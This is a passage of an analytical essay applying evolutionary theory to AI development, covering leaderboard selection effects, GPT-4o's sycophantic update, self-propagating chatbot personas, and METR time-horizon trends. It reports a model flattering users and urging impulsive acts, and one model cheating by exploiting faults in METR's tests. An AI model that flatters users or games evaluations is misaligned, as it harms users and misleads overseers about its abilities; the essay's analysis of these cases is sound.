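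Benchmarks influence those choices and many others. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace the field's use of benchmarks to the late 1980s, when US government funders, disappointed with AI, began to demand measurable progress on shared tasks. Researchers could then settle disputes by comparing scores, which helped the field grow quickly and recognise what worked. Koch and Peterson think relying on benchmarks also led the field to concentrate on ever larger neural networks, because a new approach usually scores badly at first. In terms of the fitness landscape, benchmarks favour small improvements to existing designs over new designs that must pass through a low-scoring stage before they can do better.

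Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, is meant to measure which AI models people prefer. Anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site calculates ratings from the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

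Picking the best of 27 scores raises a rating even if no version is better than the others. If all 27 are equally good and chance typically moves a rating by 10 points in either direction, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Later copies of the winner won't have the same luck, so their scores will fall back by the same amount on average. In Price's equation, this would appear as a gain from selection and an equal loss in transmission. But some of Meta's versions were presumably better than others, so part of its gain may have been real.

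Companies can also train their models on data from the Arena. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A company whose models appear often can therefore learn more about what voters like, which may help its next model do well. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, so they have a stake in how serious the problem looks. They disclose this, and the effect of choosing the best of many noisy scores is a matter of arithmetic.

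Paying customers select more directly, since their money helps fund the next round of training. They may care about price, speed or what their employer has already bought as much as about quality. Developers who build on open models have even more influence over which models leave fine-tuned descendants, because a base model reproduces each time a developer chooses it. Once developers have built their tools around a model, switching is expensive, which is one way a technology can become locked in.

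These groups don't all want the same thing, so a small, cheap model can have far more descendants than the model that leads the benchmarks. People also choose the benchmarks, which is why some writers compare AI development to breeding domestic animals rather than to evolution in the wild.

### Spreading without serving users

Dawkins claimed that a trait can spread without benefiting the people who adopt it, and this is possible at least in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that when people learn from elders other than their parents, a trait can spread even if it reduces the fitness of those who have it, as in Dawkins's example of celibate priests.

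Nettle describes an experiment in which Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas separated people's choice of which story to read from the changes they made when they retold one. People were more likely to choose disgusting stories, and disgusting content also did better in the retelling, so selection and transmission both favored it. This is a plausible case of content that spreads because it holds people's attention, although a disgusting story may contain a useful warning.

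User approval had a similar double effect on GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. To fine-tune a model, OpenAI has it answer questions, rates the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. In April 2025 the company released an update trained with an extra signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

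The company had not caught this in testing. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

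Users influenced the outcome twice. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changed the weights during training, which belongs in the transmission term, and their reactions in the A/B test helped decide which version would replace the other, which is selection. Both measured whether people liked an answer soon after reading it, so the A/B test was likely to miss the fault that the ratings had introduced. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a blog post on the episode, quotes former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe, who called using thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

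OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but the company is describing its own mistake. OpenAI calls its assessment early, says that several changes may have contributed, and gives no figures for how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered. The account also can't show how many people the flattery harmed. Still, the episode is good evidence that a company can select for something that its users like but that is bad for them.

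This case is weak evidence for selfish replicators. The trait came from training, and there is no sign that developers copied it from one model to another over many rounds. It was widely available for only a few days before OpenAI removed it. The facts can be explained by OpenAI's use of a poor measure of what its users needed, without assuming that the trait spread because of its own advantage.

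### Personas that users pass on

Chatbot personas that reportedly spread through their users come closer to what Dawkins had in mind. In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. She had collected public posts by people who believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personas had similar themes, including spirals, mystical language and AI rights. Many of the users posted texts, often written by the chatbot, meant to call up the same persona when other people pasted them into their own chats.

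If these texts work, they have the main features of a replicator. A text produces a persona, the persona encourages its user to post the text, and someone else copies it. A version that gets more people to post it will spread, whether or not it is good for them. The texts would also have higher copying-fidelity than "Auld Lang Syne", because people can paste them exactly.

But similar personas don't have to descend from one another. Millions of people talk to copies of the same model, and if its training makes long, intimate conversations drift towards spirals and mysticism, many users will meet such a persona without having seen anyone else's text. As with Sperber's star, the likeness would come from whoever is drawing, in this case the model. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Culture without copying or selection* that shared tendencies can produce and maintain a culture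 with no copying at all. Models do have such tendencies. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely to each other, tended to drift towards gratitude and spiritual themes.

Public posts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They come only from users who chose to post, not from those who closed the chat, so they can't be used to estimate reliably how common the personas are. A better test would be to give the texts to fresh copies of the model, give other copies mystical texts that nobody had circulated, and compare how often the persona appears. To show selection, researchers would also have to record several versions of a text and count how often people repost each one, as Adamic and colleagues did with chain messages on Facebook. Until someone does this, the posts are evidence that people have tried to spread personas, but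 not that the personas have evolved to spread well.

### Is there a population to count?

The difficulty of counting personas is an example of a general objection to evolutionary theories of culture. In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), the historian Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin, whose three conditions underlie many of these theories, denied that culture is a population of competing variants. *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives one of their examples, the idea of monotheism. It is unclear how anyone could count the copies of this idea in a society, or what laws of inheritance and variation it would follow. Fracchia and Lewontin thought no general laws of this kind could exist, and they saw little use in replacing history with a metaphor from biology.

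This is consistent with Lewontin's 1970 conditions, which apply to any population that meets them. In 1999 he denied that the things people call culture form such a population.

In Nettle's sharper version of the objection, one person suggests a theory, a colleague drafts a paper about it, the first person sees a flaw, and the colleague changes her mind. Each has influenced the other, so neither is the parent, and there is no fixed number of descendants to put into Price's equation. Counting renditions of a song instead of singers avoids this mutual influence, because a later rendition can't influence an earlier one. But if every rendition draws on hundreds of others, and on films and street noise, counting its parents is of little use.

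The British sociologist W. G. Runciman answered Fracchia and Lewontin in *Culture does evolve*, arguing that evolutionary theory is compatible with explaining particular events in the study of both cultures and species. Biologists explain the history of the horse by combining a general mechanism with particular facts about climates, predators and accidents, since they have no law from which to derive it. A historian of technology can do the same with prices, wars and patent disputes.

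Runciman's reply deals with the demand for general laws but not with the problem of counting descendants. A more modest defence is to give up selection where nobody can count them. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish four kinds of explanation, each a special case of the one before. The first treats culture as a population of items, the second explains how common each type is by how common it was earlier, the third adds selection, and the fourth adds replicators. They think selection explains only part of culture, because people rebuild much of what they learn instead of copying it. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, warns that models without selection may add little to what other social scientists already know.

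In AI, the objection is weaker for model weights than for training methods. A set of weights is a separate thing with a definite beginning, and a fine-tuned model usually has one parent, so researchers can count a model's descendants as biologists count chicks, at least where developers record them. Training methods are much more like monotheism. Engineers at rival companies read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and revise their ideas in response, so a method may have no identifiable parents.

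Flagship models are easy to count, but there are very few of them. If five companies each release a model and one becomes dominant, its design may have been better, or it may have had a richer owner or a lucky release date. Five cases are too few to separate these causes with an equation, and a historian who knows what happened inside the companies will probably explain the result better than a theory of selection.

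## What sets the pace of technological change

Researchers can measure how fast designs changed even when nobody can tell why one displaced another. Technology does not always evolve faster than living things. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while finches on the Galápagos Islands change measurably from one year to the next. Many writers nonetheless assume that technology evolves faster, because people can improve a tool on purpose and teach the improvement to anyone, while an animal has to wait for a useful mutation and then for its young to grow up.

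### Artefacts and animals compared

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested the assumption on 573 rates of change in artefacts. They included the length of stone points, the thickness of window glass and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. His unit was the darwin, which the following formula defines for a trait that goes from size *x*₁ to size *x*₂:

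rate = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁) / time in millions of years.

A blade that grows from 10 to 14 cm in a thousand years changes at a rate of ln(1.4)/0.001, or about 336 darwins. The logarithm makes the measure proportional, so a 2% change counts the same for a pipe stem as for a longhouse.

The artefacts changed at an average rate of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187, but these averages are misleading because the measured rate depends on the time between measurements. If a blade grows by 2% one year and shrinks by 2% the next, yearly measurements will show rapid change, while measurements two years apart will show almost none. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each group, relating rate to interval length, and compared the lines at the same interval.

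| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

Artefacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals over one year and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. Some of the fastest-changing animals live for only months, while a human generation lasts about 20 years. When Perreault left out the fossils and measured change per generation, artefacts changed faster over every interval. Technology thus lets a long-lived species change at a pace otherwise limited to short-lived ones.

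These rates measure change in size, whether or not it is an improvement, so a pipe stem that gets thinner counts as much as one that gets thicker. The fastest changes may also be missing from the data, because archaeologists often can't tell rapid change from the arrival of new people. Perreault gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster: people guide variation, and they learn from non-relatives. But we can't tell from his comparison how much each contributes. Working that out requires a model of how improvements arise.

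### How many people are learning

The Henrich and Boyd model in which everybody imitates the most skilled person makes the pace depend on the number of learners. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used it to explain technological losses in Tasmania. With *α* again for the most common shortfall in copying and *β* for the spread of results, the best of *N* learners is on average *β* ln *N* more skilled than the group's average. The next round of learners starts from that person's skill and loses *α* − 0.577*β* on average, so average skill changes by

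Δ*z̄* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − 0.577*β*).

Setting this to zero gives the threshold *N\** = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). The threshold is about 616 learners for a skill with *α*/*β* = 7 and about 1,674 for a harder skill with a ratio of 8.

The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that Tasmania had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Henrich excluded children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given craft, which left about 800 learners. A group of that size would keep improving at the easier of these two skills while gradually losing the harder one. The model can therefore explain why a society's simple tools improve while its complex ones disappear.

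Each extra learner adds less than the one before, because *N* appears only as a logarithm. Going from 100 learners to 200 adds the same 0.69*β* to each round as going from one million to two million. If the population doubled at regular intervals, the rate of progress would rise in equal steps rather than explosively.

The Tasmanian evidence is disputed. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, on Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. After that, bone tools disappeared. Henrich doubts that the climate made such tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but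 colder place, kept in touch with the mainland, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up. The points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, although the model implies that the hardest skills should be lost first. Henrich had allowed that some of the missing tools may never have existed on the island, which he considered just as puzzling, but the absence of those tools would not be evidence of decline.

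Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, in which case population size may not matter. Henrich's paper had already addressed part of this objection. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. This slows change but leaves the threshold the same unless *p* is zero. In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues cite evidence that foragers learn first from their parents and later from more successful people, such as great hunters.

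The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found an effect of population size and six did not. Four of those six linked complexity only to environmental risk, which complex tools may help people guard against. Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because archaeologists can't easily measure how many people shared information.

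Experimental results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), people built paper planes over several generations, and the smaller populations improved the most. The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured *α* and *β* for real crafts, so one can set the threshold just above or just below almost any population.

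### The adjacent possible

Henrich's model treats each skill separately, so a new tool does nothing to make other tools possible. The American biologist Stuart Kauffman starts from the opposite assumption. He calls everything that people could make in one step from what already exists the "adjacent possible", and it grows whenever they make something new. *The TAP equation* (2022), named after the theory of the adjacent possible, expresses this as

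*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *μ*)*M*ₜ + Σ *aᵢ* C(*M*ₜ, *i*).

*M*ₜ is the number of kinds of item at time *t*, *μ* is the fraction that disappears in each step, and C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from those available. The sum runs from *i* = 2 to *M*ₜ, and *aᵢ* is the fraction of combinations of *i* items that lead to something new.

If *aᵢ* is *a* multiplied by itself *i* times, so that larger combinations succeed less often, the sum simplifies to (1 + *a*)^*M* − 1 − *aM*. Suppose *a* is 0.01, no tools disappear, and a society starts with ten kinds of tool. It gains 0.0046 of a tool in the first step and needs roughly 1,040 steps to reach 20 tools. The next five doublings take about 475, 210, 85, 27 and 6 steps. By then it has more than 640 tools, and three steps later it has more than a million.

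Kauffman and others see this shape in the history of technology. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) applies the equation to about 100,000 years of slow innovation followed by the industrial revolution. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that the equation roughly describes both the development of tools since *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and the growing complexity of life.

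A rough match is weak evidence, because many equations with positive feedback give a long flat line followed by a steep one, and changing *a* moves the bend between them. *Game-Changing Innovations* also notes that the growth of prehistoric toolkits may look exponential or like a series of steps, depending on the timescale and how finely archaeologists divide it.

More seriously, the equation leaves out the people who have to try the combinations. In the last steps of the example, they would have to invent over a million things at once. Patents record a process much closer to the one in the equation, but for over a century the number of new combinations of technology codes has only kept pace with the number of patents, even though the number of possible combinations grew far faster. Inventors seem to be limited more by time and money than by a shortage of things to combine.

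Losses can also prevent the explosion. If just 0.05% of the ten tools disappeared in each step, the society would lose slightly more than it gained and never take off. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related models in which the ageing of items sometimes prevents growth from becoming infinite. *Biocosmology* (2022), co-authored by Kauffman, calls the equation "simplistic and deterministic". The equation is more useful for showing that combination can produce sudden growth than for dating it.

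### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a similar acceleration from a broader argument, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Partly as Skepticblog's *Memes and the Singularity* summarises it, the argument runs:

1. A system that stores information can build on what it has already stored.
2. Some of that information improves the means of gathering more, as nervous systems and human culture did, so growth speeds up.
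3. When one means of progress reaches its limits, another takes over.
4. Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology will make most technology a matter of information, and the acceleration will then transform civilisation beyond what anyone can imagine. Kurzweil calls this point the singularity.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is plausible, but it does not say how strong the feedback is, and everything depends on that. Let *W* be the stock of knowledge, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

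d*W*/d*t* = *kW*^*φ*,

with *k* = 0.1 per year. If *φ* = 1, knowledge grows exponentially, to about 22,000 times its starting level in a century. If *φ* = 0.5, because new ideas get harder to find, it grows only 36-fold. If *φ* = 1.5, it becomes infinite after 20 years. Knowledge produces more knowledge in all three cases, so showing that the feedback exists does not establish that growth is exponential, let alone that a singularity is coming.

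The third premise is a generalisation from past replacements, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. Engineers have often found a replacement in time, but this doesn't guarantee that they will find the next one. The fourth is subject to these uncertainties too, and it also depends on slow physical work, such as building factories, not delaying the rest.

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against how long it took for the next to arrive, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. Critics object that the milestones are hand-picked, and the selection alone can produce this pattern. If someone picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history appears to speed up tenfold each time, whatever the events were.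 Two events in the last century can't be 9,000 years apart. People also remember recent events well and tend to divide recent history more finely.

Kurzweil answered the charge by combining lists that other people had drawn up, which removes his own preferences but not a habit that everybody shares. Perreault's data have a related problem. Archaeologists usually measure recent artefacts over shorter intervals, and shorter intervals give higher rates, so technology would appear to change faster in recent times even if its pace had been constant. Perreault thinks this could account for much of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record. Some of the acceleration may still be real, but we can't tell from a chart of milestones.

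### Why improvement gets harder

A different pattern appears when people keep improving one product. Its cost tends to fall by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called the experience curve, or Wright's law. The engineer Theodore Wright described it in a 1936 study of the cost of building aircraft, and later researchers found similar patterns elsewhere. A typical drop is 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much.

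McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain this with a model of trial and error. A design has *n* components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects *d* components, including itself. In each trial, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for every component it affects. It keeps the changes if the total cost of that group falls and rejects them otherwise.

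The reason for the curve is easy to see with a single component and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, a random trial has probability *c* of finding a lower one, which is on average half of *c*. The expected saving per trial is therefore *c*²/2, which shrinks as the cost falls because successes become both rarer and smaller. The average cost after *t* trials is exactly 1/(1 + *t*), or a tenth of a unit after nine trials and a hundredth after 99.

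When components depend on one another, a trial has to find a good set of costs for the whole group at once, which is less likely the larger the group is. In the long run, cost falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/(*γd*)),

where *γ* measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. With *γ* = 1, a doubling of trials cuts cost by 50% if *d* = 1, by about 21% if *d* = 3, and by only 7% if *d* = 10. To halve the cost, designers need twice as many trials in the first case, eight times as many in the second, and 1,024 times as many in the third. The number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate, so a design with thousands of nearly independent parts can improve faster than a small one in which everything affects everything else.

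In real designs, some components have more connections than others. Each component improves mainly through the smallest group that includes it, and the whole design eventually improves only as fast as its slowest component. In simulations with seven components, McNerney and colleagues found that costs fell steadily if several components were equally slow, because their lucky trials averaged out. If one component was much slower than the rest, it eventually made up nearly all the cost. The total then stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever a trial improved that component. Sudden drops in cost can therefore come from the same process as a steady decline, without any exceptional invention.

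The model's trials are blind, and according to the paper presenting the model, an intelligent designer should do better. The size of the improvement depends on whether the designer's advantage grows. Suppose that designers' knowledge makes each of their trials worth fifty blind ones. With *γd* = 3, the technology's cost would eventually be about 27% of what blind designers would reach after the same number of trials, but each further doubling of trials would still cut it by only 21%. To make cost fall by more with each doubling, designers would have to reduce the dependence between parts or keep getting better at guessing.

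The model also assumes that the network of connections never changes, although engineers often redesign a product so that its parts interfere less. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this model and its predecessors leave out the exchange between science and technology, which is one source of new building blocks in Arthur's theory. The formula is hard to test because nobody counts trials, so researchers have to substitute cumulative production, research spending or time. *γ* is also difficult to measure separately from *d*. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing engineers' maps of real designs with the cost histories of the same products, but they did not do this themselves.

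### How well past trends predict costs

A forecaster can use an experience curve, also known as Wright's law, without knowing what causes it. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year. This fits the generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two laws give the same forecast as long as production grows at a constant percentage rate. They differ if a government pays for a sudden increase in production. Wright's law then implies that cost will fall sooner, while the forecast from Moore's law stays the same because it depends only on time.

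Past data barely distinguish the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used each law to make forecasts and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. A good fit to an experience curve is therefore weak evidence that production itself brings costs down.

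Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large such errors usually are. They used cost records for 53 technologies and hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data up to a past date and checking the forecast against later data. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which cost falls by some average amount each year, plus a random shock that is somewhat correlated with the shocks of neighbouring years.

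Ignoring that correlation, one can work out the uncertainty by hand. Let *K* be the typical size of a yearly shock. Over *τ* years, the shocks add up to a variance of *K*²*τ*. The forecaster also has to estimate the average trend from *m* past changes, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast, adding *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The total is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Suppose that a technology's cost has been falling by 10% a year and *K* is 0.1. The best forecast is that in ten years the cost will be 35% of what it is today. If the forecast is based on only five past changes, the cost has about a two-thirds chance of being between 20% and 60% of today's. With 20 past changes, that range narrows to 24–51%. When a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true trend. This is a reason to be cautious about long extrapolations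 of AI trends that are only a few years old.

After Farmer and Lafond adjusted for each technology's variability and the length of the forecast, the forecast errors for many technologies followed nearly the same distribution. Forecasters can therefore use the errors for other technologies to estimate a realistic margin of error for one. This is the best evidence available here that technological change is predictable in a statistical sense, though it concerns costs and not the invention of new kinds of device. Technologies that failed early leave no long cost record, so the method may look more reliable than it would be for a technology whose success is still uncertain.

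### Selection or accumulation

Forecasts of this kind need no Darwinian assumptions. Farmer and Lafond's random walk describes a series of costs, which could come from competing firms or from one state laboratory following a plan. Kurzweil speaks of evolution, but his argument assumes only that knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, which would be true even of a single scholar who never died or forgot anything. Kauffman's equation requires old items to remain available for new combinations, but it gives every combination of the same size the same chance of success. There is no selection, because no item spreads by being better than another.

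McNerney's model comes closer to evolution because it varies a design blindly and keeps whatever works. But it follows only one design, and a single workshop revising one product would produce the same curve. The model meets Lewontin's conditions only if one treats each proposed change as competing with the existing design, and whichever is rejected as leaving no descendants.

Henrich's model is Darwinian without that adjustment. Learners differ in skill, and they inherit some of it from the person they copy. They all copy the most skilled person, so only that person has cultural descendants. In Price's equation, *β* ln *N* is the selection term and the average loss in copying is the transmission term.

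A steep curve of progress is therefore evidence of accumulation but not of selection. Evidence of selection would have to be an effect that accumulation alone doesn't predict. One such effect, in Henrich's model, is that progress depends on differences between learners. If all learners made the same mistakes, *β* would be zero and skill would decline, however many people were learning.

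## The pace of AI progress: steady trends and jumps

Most charts of AI progress rise smoothly, as one might expect if AI evolves through many small improvements. But a smooth chart can hide large changes in design, and steady selection can lead to a sudden leap in ability, as it may have done in our ancestors. Whether the record supports the evolutionary model therefore depends on the changes that produced these trends.

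### Small steps and bursts

Biologists have a mathematical reason to expect small steps. Ronald Fisher imagined an organism with *n* independent features, at a distance *d* from the best possible design. A random change of size *r* brings it closer with a probability of about

1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. For a knife with 100 features, a random change equal to 1% of the distance to the best design is an improvement 48% of the time. A change of 10% helps 31% of the time, and a change of 40% only 2% of the time, because large changes nearly always spoil something. The argument assumes blind changes, so an engineer who knows roughly which way to go can take bigger steps.

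Darwin expected gradual change and blamed the sudden appearance of new species in the rocks on missing fossils. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that many of the sudden appearances were real. According to their theory of punctuated equilibrium, a typical species hardly changes for millions of years, and most change happens in short bursts when a small population splits off. These bursts can last tens of thousands of years, which is short by geological standards but long enough for ordinary selection, so the theory doesn't require giant mutations.

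Sergi Valverde and Ricard Solé found a similar pattern in software. In *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages* (2015), they reconstructed which languages had influenced which. New languages appeared in bursts, when designers recombined parts of earlier ones to suit new technical and social niches. This is evidence of bursts in variety, but programming did not necessarily get much better in the years when many languages appeared.

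AI Impacts, a research group, looked instead for jumps in the performance of past technologies, and measured each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived at once. Its study, which Katja Grace summarised in 2020, found ten jumps that were clearly worth more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The group searched partly where people suspected a jump, so these counts exaggerate how common large jumps are. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump worth even ten years.

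Grace had also compared progress in software and hardware in 2013, using chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem. Hernandez and Brown (2020) report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that she found software tended to improve incrementally, along a fairly smooth curve. She warned that her examples probably overstated the typical rate, since people notice problems where progress is fast.

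### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of recent AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the horizon, the chance of success is

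*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of five hours and *k* = 1, a model would complete 80% of 75-minute tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
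| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, growing 3.6-fold a year. From 2024 on, it doubled every 89 days, growing 17-fold a year. Most later estimates fall between these rates, with a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year. In May 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

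The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With its previous set of tasks, METR had found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%, which made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

METR then began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted a few weeks earlier that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but now thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Lee (2026), however, concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent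 acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting faults in the tests, so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of a model released two and a half months earlier, so it looked like a jump on the chart. By AI Impacts' measure, though, it was about two months ahead of a trend in which the horizon doubles every four months, or five months ahead of the older, slower trend. Even a horizon of 66 hours would have put it less than two years ahead.

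Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, when the best models were already past that range.

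*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The rate is more reliable than the level because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

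### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has risen 14 to 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about three times a year at the current rate, which agrees with the four-month estimates.

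Scores on single tests rise much less steadily. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored about 0.5% in spring 2026 and 30% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with supporting software that other developers could not use. The foundation's president calls this "a meaningful step change" in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in scores. If a game requires 50 correct moves in a row and developers repeatedly halve a model's error rate, starting from 10% per move, the model's chance of finishing the game goes from 0.5% to 8%, then 28%, then 53%.

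In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doubts that either could have sustained it for so long.

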